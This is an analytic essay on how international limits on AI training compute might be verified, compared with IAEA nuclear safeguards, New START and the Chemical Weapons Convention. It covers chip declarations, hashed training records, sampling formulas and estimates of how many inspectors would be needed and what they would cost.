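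A limit on AI training measured in FLOP could be out of date within three years, while a limit on enrichment measured in separative work units (SWU) would still mean the same thing in thirty years. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a particular skill every year. After three years, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10²⁴. Training it in sixty days, which once required 10,000 chips, now requires 1,250, or about 420 if new chips are also three times as fast. If the treaty limit is still 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer can train an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the permitted compute.

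Baker and Shavit both recognize this in their 2023 papers. Baker says in a footnote that a compute threshold should ideally change over time so that it continues to cover high-risk development. Shavit suggests tightening enforcement to catch smaller runs, but admits that inspectors would then have to sample more chips. He also notes that his system cannot reliably detect runs below a certain size, because they could be done on a combination of older chips without the necessary security features and consumer chips that nobody monitors. If a government lowered its legal threshold below that size, it would have no means of verifying compliance.

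Shavit answers that the most worrying training runs may be those at the frontier, which produce capabilities new to society and will probably continue to need many chips. This argument is good if the treaty is meant to give people time to adapt to each new generation of models, but it fails if the treaty is meant to prevent anyone from ever gaining a particular capability, such as the ability to design a serious cyberattack. Nuclear nonproliferation has a fixed aim of this second kind, since a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city.

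Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes a fixed aim even harder to meet. The small model learns some of the larger one's abilities with much less compute than the original training took, and the developer may need only the larger model's outputs, not its weights. Having enriched uranium gives no comparable help in enriching more.

### What Baker's comparison includes

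An appendix to Baker's paper compares the nuclear and AI cases point by point. He finds that both involve equipment with peaceful and dangerous uses, secrets that inspectors should not learn, and rules that bind companies as well as governments. In both, states could choose between two-party and many-party treaties, and a verification system might have to withstand deception by a major state. Inspectors in both cases can also benefit from accounting, of uranium in one and chips in the other.

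One of Shavit's four differences makes AI easier to verify than nuclear weapons, because the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated while uranium sources and nuclear plants are relatively dispersed. The other three make it harder. States negotiated nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, whereas some of the dangers of AI were still speculative in 2023. There was also no precedent for inspecting code, chips and models. Finally, AI has no equivalent of environmental sampling, which the IAEA used to find processed uranium at all three suspected sites it sampled in Iran, a result Iran struggled to explain. Shavit's weight snapshots are meant to fill this gap, since the firmware would create a trace that training does not leave by itself.

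Baker leaves open whether inspecting the necessary amount of equipment would be affordable, and whether inspectors could confirm compliance in AI without seeing valuable secrets, as nuclear inspectors largely do.

The list of differences omits the ease of copying models and the fall in compute requirements, which appears only in the footnote on thresholds. Both affect Baker's claim that accounting is a similarity. Uranium accounts stay useful for years because the material remains countable and a kilogram remains as significant as before. Inspectors cannot use a chip account to track copies of existing models, and the same number of chips can produce a more capable model each year.

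### Models that already exist

For more than thirty years, governments have discussed a treaty to stop the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The treaty might not cover the material they already hold. At the United Nations in September 1993, President Clinton called for a ban on new production for weapons, and the General Assembly backed negotiations that December. States have still not negotiated the treaty. The wider politics do not look promising either. The conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

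States disagree about which material a fissile material cutoff would cover. An American proposal includes all highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, while a Russian one includes only uranium enriched above 90 percent. Under the Russian definition, a state could keep making 60 percent uranium. Iran had 440 kilograms of it before the 2025 strikes. Holdren estimates that this was enough for four or five bombs without further enrichment, though they would be too heavy for a missile. Governments understand the physics of uranium and still disagree on a threshold, so they are unlikely to find it easier to agree on one for training compute.

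States also disagree about existing stocks of fissile material. Pakistan has objected that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's advantage. A treaty that limited new training runs would draw the same objection, because developers that had finished their largest models before the treaty took effect would keep them, and latecomers would have to stay behind.

Existing nuclear stocks can shrink. Each bomb uses up material, and a state can dilute material it no longer wants, as Russia did under the Megatons to Megawatts program. The WISE Uranium Project calculates in *Uranium Downblending* that one tonne of 93 percent uranium, mixed with natural uranium, makes 28 tonnes of reactor fuel. In the cases it examines, at most 80 percent of the original separative work survives the mixing, so a government that changed its mind would have to repeat some of the enrichment. Inspectors can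 measure the uranium before and after mixing. Running a model does not use it up, however, and inspectors who watched a company delete one would not know whether the company had another copy.

A limit on new runs would also leave in place the chips already sold. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of them in 2023, many without the security features that his system requires, and warned that governments might be unable to modify or even find them. He expects these chips to matter less as newer ones become faster. Old models may not lose importance in the same way, because developers can apply training methods discovered after the treaty to models trained before it.

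## What can declarations of chips and training runs prove?

The simplest way for a government to locate AI chips is to require their owners to report them. Arms-control treaties have relied on similar declarations for decades, even between states that did not trust each other. But the party making a declaration may have the most reason to lie, so the declaration's value depends on what inspectors can compare it with.

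### How states declare uranium, missiles and chemicals

The IAEA's safeguards work like bookkeeping. Plant operators keep an account of the nuclear material in each area of the plant, and inspectors compare it with what they find there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should end with 550. If inspectors find only 548, two kilograms are unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal, because material sticks to pipes and scales are never exact. The IAEA therefore defines a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one weapon. Baker puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and notes that critics consider these figures several times too high.

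Operators of some plants must also declare certain deliveries on arrival and keep them on site for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at short notice, so the operator has to commit to a figure before knowing whether anyone will check it.

These accounts can reveal false reports of past production as well as missing material. When North Korea accepted comprehensive safeguards, the first inspections revealed that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a declared plant under such safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead. The accounts may have deterred diversion, but states could still cheat more easily by building secret facilities.

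Under New START, the United States and Russia declared individual weapons in lists that they exchanged in full every six months. The lists included the dimensions of each type of missile, so that inspectors could identify one with a tape measure. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried before the inspectors chose one to examine. Some of the exchanged data was of little use. Baker cites the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, who wrote that New START did not need data from missile test flights, but that some senators insisted on it because it had been so important under START I.

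The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to an entire civilian industry, so it sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets quantities above which member states must declare a plant.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none outside research | 100 grams for a research laboratory |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne for most chemicals on the list |
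| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules determine what states must report, but its ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The attack was still illegal, and the following year the convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

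An AI agreement could use similar tiers, with a high compute threshold for reporting ordinary training runs and a lower one for runs that use data such as code for cyberattacks. It could also ban dangerous runs even when they are too small to report. A laboratory can identify thiodiglycol even if the drum is mislabeled, but inspectors would have to rely on the developer's description of its data to place a training run in a tier, unless they had a way to check it.

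### Why a false declaration is still useful

Baker argues that requiring declarations helps even when a state lies, because the state must then tell a more detailed lie. If Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, the United States would need to know about many of Russia's missile bases to prove the figure false. If Russia had to report the number at each base, a visit to a single base could expose the lie.

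Detailed lies are also harder to keep consistent. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA later concluded that the building had very likely been a secret reactor.

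A duty to declare also makes it more suspicious when inspectors find something a state has left out. Under the Additional Protocol, states must report some places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge factories. Baker points out that an unreported factory is strong evidence of other secret activity, because states seldom have a peaceful reason to hide one. Finding the factory would be less suspicious if nobody had been required to report it. The same would apply to AI. If a state had to declare its AI chips, failing to declare 20,000 of them in an unmarked warehouse would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the chips were used for. Without that duty, the discovery would show only that somebody owns a data center.

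### Two ways to keep an account of chips

Baker's hypothetical treaty would require each state to report to an international organization the cutting-edge AI chips on its territory and the machines that make such chips. States would have to give their locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers, and keep the report up to date. Data-center-quality chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites and places that destroy old chips, or in transit between these for a limited time, so a chip found anywhere else would break the rules. Baker leaves open exactly which chips the treaty would cover.

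He also adapts the IAEA's rule on deliveries. Data centers and warehouses would have to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them, so that a site could not answer every request to see a chip by claiming to have just shipped it.

Under Shavit's proposal for a chip-owner directory, a consortium of governments would count chips as factories make them, and owners would have to report resales and damage. Inspectors would sample chips and check their serial numbers against the directory. A match would also show that the owner had not secretly sold the sampled chip.

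The directory is the stronger check on owners because its starting figure comes from someone else. If factories delivered 50,000 chips to a company and the company declares 40,000, the gap is visible before any inspector travels. Under Baker's arrangement, the state supplies the first figure, though inspectors would also verify it at the factories. The two ideas can be combined by using the directory to test the declaration.

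Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. They can be counted individually, whereas some uranium sticks to pipes, so chip records should balance exactly. The most likely innocent reason for a discrepancy is that chips break. Shavit would have the authorities investigate if a large number of one owner's chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition. Chips already sold are a bigger problem, because new factory records would not cover them. Inspectors would have to rely on what the owners declared, as the IAEA did when North Korea first declared its plutonium.

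### Committing to an account of training runs

Inspectors also need to know what the chips did. An article in War on the Rocks, a security publication, suggests that once governments have located a data center, an agreement could require its operator to provide logs of its use. Developers would be reluctant to hand over complete logs, because the logs reveal training data and methods.

Shavit proposes that the developer at first report only hashes of its training transcripts. Later it would open the transcripts on a closed group of computers that both sides trust. A program there would confirm that the transcripts match the hashes and then test whether they are genuine. The developer would have to commit to its transcripts before knowing the tests. Shavit compares this to the IAEA, which does not reveal all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

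A hash proves only that a file has not changed since its owner made the commitment, so the hash of a false transcript is as valid as the hash of a true one. Like Russia's base-by-base figures, the hash is useful because it commits the developer to a detailed account that cannot be changed once inspectors start asking questions.

Shavit proposes strengthening this by having developers commit to their settings and training data before a run begins. The chip would log a hash of this plan and later take its weight snapshots at random moments. The developer does not know at the start when the snapshots will come or what the weights will be then, so it cannot write a false plan that leads to them. Shavit admits that this is hard to extend to some reinforcement learning, where the model produces training data during the run and the developer cannot hash it in advance. This exception matters more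 now than in 2023 because the use of reinforcement learning has grown.

Companies could publish hashes of this kind without waiting for a treaty. States have sometimes made unilateral declarations, usually hoping that others will follow. *Stockpile declarations* (Fetter 2003) gives the example of Britain publishing the size of its military plutonium stocks. Shavit expects voluntary hashes to show that the method works and help create an industry standard, but he says they would not prove that a company had trained no other models.

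### Warhead lists in cryptographic escrow

Nuclear specialists had already worked on ways for a state to commit to a declaration before revealing its contents. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested in 2005 that cryptography could help states share sensitive information about their arsenals. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) proposed that states publish a hash of their warhead inventory and reveal selected entries as inspections required.

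Two years later the same researchers designed a version for North Korea with the computer scientist Edward Felten. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose bombing targets if talks failed. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten lay a grid of 151,200 points over the country, each about a mile from the next. For every point, North Korea would write an entry describing a site or recording that there is none, and then hash the entry. It would join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat this until a single hash remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

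North Korea would publish only the final hash, which would fit on a slip of paper. To reveal one site, it would hand over that entry and the eighteen neighboring hashes needed to recalculate the final one. If the result matched, the United States would know the entry had been in the original declaration but would learn nothing about the other points. Each entry would contain a secret random number, so that nobody could identify the empty points by hashing a guess. It would also include a random number from an outside party, to prove that North Korea had not prepared the entry before that number existed.

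Because the scheme includes empty entries, leaving out a site would mean making a specific false statement that a visit could expose. If the United States suspected a site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the entry for that point. If the entry described a site, inspectors could visit it later. If it recorded nothing, North Korea would have to admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden was happening there.

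A collection of hashed training transcripts has no such empty entries, so if a developer leaves out a run, there is no visible gap. A closer match to the North Korean grid would have an entry for each chip in each hour, recording the chip's job or that it was idle. For 10,000 chips over sixty days, that is 14.4 million entries, which a computer can hash easily. Shavit gets a similar effect by sampling chips from the directory and demanding a transcript for every snapshot found on them.

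Warheads are also easier to check than training runs once an entry in a declaration is opened, because inspectors can still count the warheads, while a training run may have ended months earlier.

Later proposals deal with warheads that move. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) developed mock American and Russian "passports", strings of data describing each warhead. The owner would update a warhead's passport after every movement, and the two sides would exchange the passports as hashes. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) adds formal rules for movements and changes of status, and links each new commitment to the earlier ones so that a state could not change a warhead's history without detection. A chip passport could work similarly. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes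 how a state might make an encrypted declaration of its missile silos, use public random numbers to select some, and show satellites that they are empty. This method relies on satellites being able to see that a silo is empty, and they cannot see what a data center is computing.

The hash functions are well tested, but a treaty meant to last decades would have to plan for them to become less secure. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under an older standard called SHA-1. Philippe and his co-authors suggest combining several hash functions, so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of them does. There is much less diplomatic experience with such an escrow. AI proposals that cite one are borrowing a design that no treaty in force uses.

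### What a cross-check would catch at one data center

Suppose an operator declares a hall with 10,000 AI chips. Each draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy, including its share of the cooling, so the hall should use 14 megawatts. Over sixty days the chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The operator reports that 6,000 chips trained a model throughout and the other 4,000 answered customers' questions. If each training chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, the training run should total about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). An inspector can compare the chip count, the electricity records and the list of jobs.

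| What the operator really did | What the comparison shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ran another 2,000 chips in the same hall | The hall used 16.8 megawatts | Caught |
| Reported the training run at half its true size | 4.3 million chip-hours have no job | Caught, unless the operator invents another job |
| Trained a forbidden model on the 4,000 "customer" chips | All three figures agree | Missed |
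| Got 25 percent more work out of each chip than it reported | All three figures agree | Missed |
| Used forbidden data in the declared run | All three figures agree | Missed |
| Ran a second data center elsewhere | Nothing at this site is wrong | Missed |

Inspectors can catch the first lie only if the electricity figure comes from someone else, such as the power company. An operator that supplies all three numbers can make them agree. The third lie is the most serious, because 4,000 chips could complete a run of 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Inspectors would need evidence from the chips themselves to detect this lie.

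Small discrepancies would be as common as in a uranium plant, because chips do not always run at full power and cooling takes more electricity in hot weather. If inspectors could predict the hall's electricity use only to within 5 percent, the operator could hide 500 chips within that margin. In sixty days, those chips could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the figure Shavit lists for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

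A mismatch would therefore only start an inquiry. The IAEA normally asks the state for an explanation first, and the US-Russian treaties had joint commissions for such questions. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the collapse of the INF Treaty that governments should use these channels early and, where possible, in private, because public accusations make positions harder to change.

### Reporting duties in 2026

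No treaty requires states to declare their AI chips, and no international body keeps a directory like the one Shavit proposes. The United States came closest in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the speed Shavit assumes. Companies also had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

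The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or once the company knows that it will. The Commission's guidelines let the company estimate the figure either from the chips and hours used or from the size of the model and its training data. An outsider with both estimates could compare them, although both would come from the same company. The Commission has the power to check by demanding documents and evaluating the model. But the Act sets up no routine inspections of chips, and evaluating a finished model is a poor way to measure how much compute went into it.

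A separate European rule requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. These reports could supply the electricity figure in a cross-check, but they do not list AI chips or training runs. Both European rules exempt systems or sites used only for military purposes, which are the ones a treaty between rival states would most need to cover.

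## How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors could catch an operator training a forbidden model on declared chips if they found a weight snapshot from the run on just one of those chips. But no inspectorate could examine all of the world's millions of AI chips. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem in stores with thousands of containers of uranium or plutonium, so they measure a random selection.

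### How the IAEA chooses a sample

Before inspectors visit a store, the IAEA has to decide how much missing material they should be able to notice, how soon, and how reliably. The amount is usually one significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The deadline depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The current IAEA glossary gives estimates of 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of either, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for less enriched uranium.

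The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary set matching deadlines for detecting missing material, from one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside spent fuel to a year for less enriched uranium. In theory, a state with plutonium metal could finish making weapon parts before a monthly check revealed the loss.

For reliability, the agency commonly chooses a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detection. A formula then gives the number of containers to measure:

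n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers in the store, and β is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency will accept (0.1 for 90 percent detection). D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to collect a significant quantity. If a store holds 1,000 cans with one kilogram of plutonium in each, D is 8, and inspectors must measure 251 cans for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty can. They must measure 83 for a 50 percent chance and 28 for a 20 percent chance.

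When each container holds only a small part of a significant quantity, the formula gives a 90 percent chance of detection if inspectors measure about 2.3 containers for every significant quantity in the store, however many containers there are. (The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10.) If the same tonne of plutonium were in 10,000 small cans, they would have to measure 284.

An inspector may select a falsified can and still not notice anything wrong with it. A state could replace a can with a dummy, or take a little material from each of many cans. The IAEA therefore distinguishes the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of recognizing it, and warns that the real chance of detection may be lower than the formula gives. The agency can also choose inspection dates at random and make some visits unannounced, which gives operators less opportunity to prepare.

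### The same calculation for chips

Shavit derives his formula from the odds of tossing a weighted coin, not from IAEA practice, but its parts correspond closely to the agency's.

| | IAEA | Shavit |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors want to notice | The loss of one significant quantity | A training run of more than H operations (FLOP) |
| Deadline | One month to one year | Tm days after the run ends (30 in his example) |
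| Chance of detection | 20, 50 or 90 percent | p (90 percent in his example) |
| What inspectors select at random | Containers in a declared store | Chips in the directory |
| Evidence of a violation | Missing material | A snapshot from the forbidden run, or signs of tampering |

His deadline has a weaker basis than the IAEA's, which depends on how long it takes to convert nuclear material into a weapon. A developer can use a finished model immediately, so there is no conversion time to base a deadline on.

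In each period of Tm days, inspectors must examine s chips, where

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))·(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · Tm/T

C is the number of chips the owner has, a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day. The run needs H/(aT) chips, and dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly selected chip is one of them. The chance that a chip used in the run has saved at least one snapshot is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). If chips save one every ten days on average and the period is thirty days, this chance is 95 percent. Multiplying by Tm/T spreads the work over several rounds of inspection when a run lasts longer than one period.

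Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the speed Shavit assumes. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days would take about 3,860 of them, or 3.9 percent. Inspectors who examined 62 chips at random that month would have a 90 percent chance of finding a snapshot from the run.

The formula becomes much simpler when the run takes up only a small share of the owner's chips. For small x, log(1 − x) is close to −x, and T then cancels out:

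samples per year ≈ [−ln(1 − p) / (1 − e^(−f·Tm))] · (365·a·C/H)

With Shavit's values, the part in square brackets is 2.30/0.95, or about 2.4. The other part is the number of runs of size H that all the owner's chips could complete in a year. Inspectors therefore need about 2.4 samples a year for every forbidden run the owner could complete in that time. This is close to the nuclear rule of 2.3 containers per significant quantity, but slightly higher to allow for chips that happen to hold no snapshot.

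Under this approximation, the number of samples doubles if there are twice as many chips, if the limit is halved, or if the desired chance of detection rises from 90 to 99 percent. To find a run within a week of its end instead of a month, inspectors would need about 4.6 samples per possible run, because only half the chips would save a snapshot in that time. More frequent snapshots would reduce this number but interrupt the chips' work more often.

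Training more slowly on fewer chips would do little to help a developer avoid detection. With half as many chips, any one sample would be half as likely to include one of them, but the run would take twice as long, so inspectors would take twice as many samples during it. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to a hundred times its original length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time does not help either, because the chips save the same total number of snapshots, and more chips hold a snapshot.

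### From 232 inspectors to about 300

Shavit calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need 24,300 samples a year to catch a training run the size of GPT-3, but only 771 for a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 60 for one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

He also estimates the inspections needed worldwide a few years ahead, assuming 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need roughly 232,000 samples a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere. (This figure matches a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP; a run of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP gives 229,000 samples.) If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

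Shavit imagined a stock of chips with the computing power of 30 million H100s, which the real stock has probably already passed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the chips sold so far could together perform as many operations as more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates this figure to January 8. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach the equivalent of about 39 million H100s by the end of 2026.

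A count in H100-equivalents is enough for the calculation, because the approximation depends on the chips' total speed, not their number. The figures below are calculated from Shavit's speed for an H100, his 90 percent chance of detection and his 1,000 chips per inspector.

| Size of run, H | Samples a year with 15 million H100-equivalents | Samples a year with 39 million | Inspectors for 39 million |
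|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,150,000 | 2,980,000 | 2,980 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 115,000 | 298,000 | 298 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11,500 | 29,800 | 30 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,300 | 6,000 | 6 |

Shavit's conclusion about a run of 10²⁵ FLOP still holds, since 298 inspectors would make an organization about the size of the IAEA. The last row shows the size of the training run for xAI's model Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI. In theory, six inspectors could monitor the whole world for another run of that size.

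These numbers are rough. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two, and they include chips that owners have since retired. Shavit counted operations on 16-bit numbers, but developers now also train with 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, the number of inspectors rises from 298 to about 590. Shavit also assumes that training uses a chip's full rated speed. If developers get only 40 percent of it, the number falls from 298 to about 120.

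Growth over time affects the number of inspectors more than these corrections do. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 775 inspectors a year later and 2,000 the year after. But the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If governments raised the limit at that rate, the number of inspectors needed would fall by about half each year. Shavit's system therefore gets cheaper if it is used to monitor the largest models, but using it to permanently prevent a particular capability would quickly become unaffordable.

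Many of the selected chips would be housed together. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But inspectors could not save effort by visiting only the best-known AI developers, because Epoch AI finds that much of that power is used elsewhere. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, so a sample drawn evenly from the world's stock would mean about seven inspections in the United States for every one in China.

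A government that oversees a single company has an easier task. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Checking those for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 7,600 to 19,000 samples a year and 8 to 19 inspectors.

### Assumptions that could raise the number

Shavit's 90 percent chance of detection applies only to runs of at least twice the limit of H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't show a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. Inspectors need a later snapshot, and Shavit calculates their chance of finding one from the next H operations. By the same arithmetic, they would have about a 68 percent chance of detecting a run of 1.5 times the limit and about a 20 percent chance of detecting a run of 1.1 times the limit.

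He replies that missing a violation of less than double the limit may do little harm, since models improve slowly as compute grows. Governments could also halve H, which would double the number of samples. But they would then have to set the legal limit at half the size that worries them, because a snapshot can only prove a violation of the limit in force.

Shavit expects that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, or four to five every working day, but nobody has shown this. He recommends practice inspections to find out what they would cost. Matching a serial number and reading a log should not take long, but the inspector also has to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chip's logging hardware, which could require careful work with a microscope. If each inspector managed only 100 chips a year, the job would take 2,980 inspectors instead of 298. Shavit suggests bringing servers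 to a neutral site, after their owners have removed sensitive parts such as storage drives, so that one inspector could examine many chips without traveling.

A higher limit would ease this problem. If 280 inspectors shared the 6,000 samples needed for runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each would check about 21 chips a year and could spend two weeks on every one.

Shavit's 90 percent is also only the chance of selecting a chip with incriminating evidence. He assumes inspectors would recognize that evidence, whereas the IAEA treats recognition as a separate probability. If inspectors noticed tampering on only half of the altered chips, they could compensate by examining twice as many. Examining more chips would not help against a convincing forgery, because one training transcript covers every chip in a run, and a false transcript that passes the tests for one chip will probably pass for the next. Random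 sampling works better for plutonium because no single false document can account for all the cans.

Some chips would be outside the sample. Shavit knows of no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or running a climate simulation, so he would exempt a fraction of chips from logging, and he would like to exempt others for teaching and small-scale research. If one percent of the estimated stock at the end of 2026 were exempt, that would be 390,000 H100-equivalents. At 400 trillion operations per second each, these chips could complete 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in sixty days, more than it took to train Grok 4.

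This could happen only if the exempt chips were under common control and well connected. Limiting each owner's exemptions would reduce the danger, but the limit would have to be strict, since about 4,800 H100-equivalents are enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in sixty days. Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempt chips but does not settle how inspectors would later confirm that the owner had complied. Sampling from the directory, however extensive, would also miss any chips not listed in it.

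Companies could also split a forbidden run among themselves, perhaps because their government ordered them to. Suppose ten companies with 100,000 H100s each contribute a tenth of the 3,860 chips in the earlier example. If inspectors audit only one company and examine 62 of its chips, their chance of finding the run drops from 90 to 20 percent. They can raise it back to 90 percent by examining 62 chips at every company, 620 in all. Shavit therefore recommends treating all owners in the world as one, which is why his global estimate is much larger than his figures for single companies.

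The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once so that they cannot collude by lending each other material to cover a shortage during an inspection. Serial numbers should already make such lending difficult with chips. This method doesn't address the shared training run, in which every chip is where its owner says it is.

### What the inspections would cost

Baker concluded from rough calculations that inspections would require about as much funding and interruption at sites as states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation, or less. His conclusion applies to rules on compute-intensive work in data centers, provided developers cannot get around those rules with ordinary chips.

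The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, or about $540,000 for each of its 280 inspectors. That money also has to pay for laboratories, equipment and support staff. At the same rate, 298 chip inspectors would cost about $160 million a year. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle data center alone at $35 billion. Even ten times as many inspectors would cost less per year than 5 percent of that sum. The cost of inspectors is therefore unlikely to prevent such a system, although the difficulty of finding and training 3,000 people who can recognize a tampered chip might.

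The owners could face a larger bill than the inspectorate. Shavit lists three sources of expense. Chips lose computing time when they pause to save snapshots. Training transcripts need storage, and each saved copy of a model in them may take up terabytes. Repeating parts of a run as a check takes more computing. He expects these costs to rise in proportion to the owner's computing power and says a 1 percent overhead would be much easier to accept than 20 percent. At New Carlisle alone, 1 percent of the capital cost is $350 million, more than two years' pay and equipment for the whole inspectorate, and 20 percent is $7 billion. Baker counts such expenses separately from inspections. He says research on cheaper methods and limits on the scope of the rules could, in theory, keep the total close to the cost of nuclear nonproliferation.

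## Could challenge inspections find an undeclared data center?

To find chips that are missing from the directory, inspectors would need access to undeclared sites. In 1991, the IAEA discovered that Iraq had been working on uranium enrichment in places it had not declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared there in order. Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had no routine right to enter, and Iraq was building larger enrichment plants elsewhere.

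After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons program and gave inspectors far wider access. Even then, in June 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a base near Fallujah while trucks carried off large enrichment machines. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and the guards fired warning shots. Baker concludes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this drove governments to strengthen the inspection system.

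The Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements that Iraq and most other states had signed already required the IAEA to check that no nuclear material was missing from a state's declaration. But they gave inspectors little information about, or access to, places without nuclear material. The IAEA could fix some of this under its existing powers, for example by taking environmental samples in declared plants. For the rest it needed the states' consent, and in 1997 its Board of Governors approved the model for the Additional Protocol. Under the protocol, a state must describe every building on a nuclear site, including those without nuclear material, which addresses what happened at Tuwaitha. The protocol binds only the states that accept it, and more than 140 have.

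Baker finds no known major failure of comprehensive safeguards combined with an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because he counts at most a few attempts at serious violations and could not count a secret program that nobody has discovered.

### Three ways into a place the state has not offered

Proposals for AI often call any short-notice visit a challenge inspection. Arms control has three separate procedures, and they have worked out very differently.

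The oldest form of challenge inspection is the IAEA's special inspection. Comprehensive safeguards agreements allow one when the agency decides that a state's information is inadequate. The agency must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement to enter additional places, although the Board of Governors can demand access in urgent cases. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992 to clear up questions about secret nuclear work by its former regime. In 1993, after finding a discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium accounts, the IAEA requested one at two sites there. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency did not request one in Syria, even after Syria refused further visits to Dair Alzour.

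The Additional Protocol introduced complementary access, which lets inspectors ask to see any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. They do not have to suspect anything. They can also visit some of the other places a state has reported, and can ask to take environmental samples at places it has not reported. If the state cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy them in another way, such as by offering access to a neighboring location.

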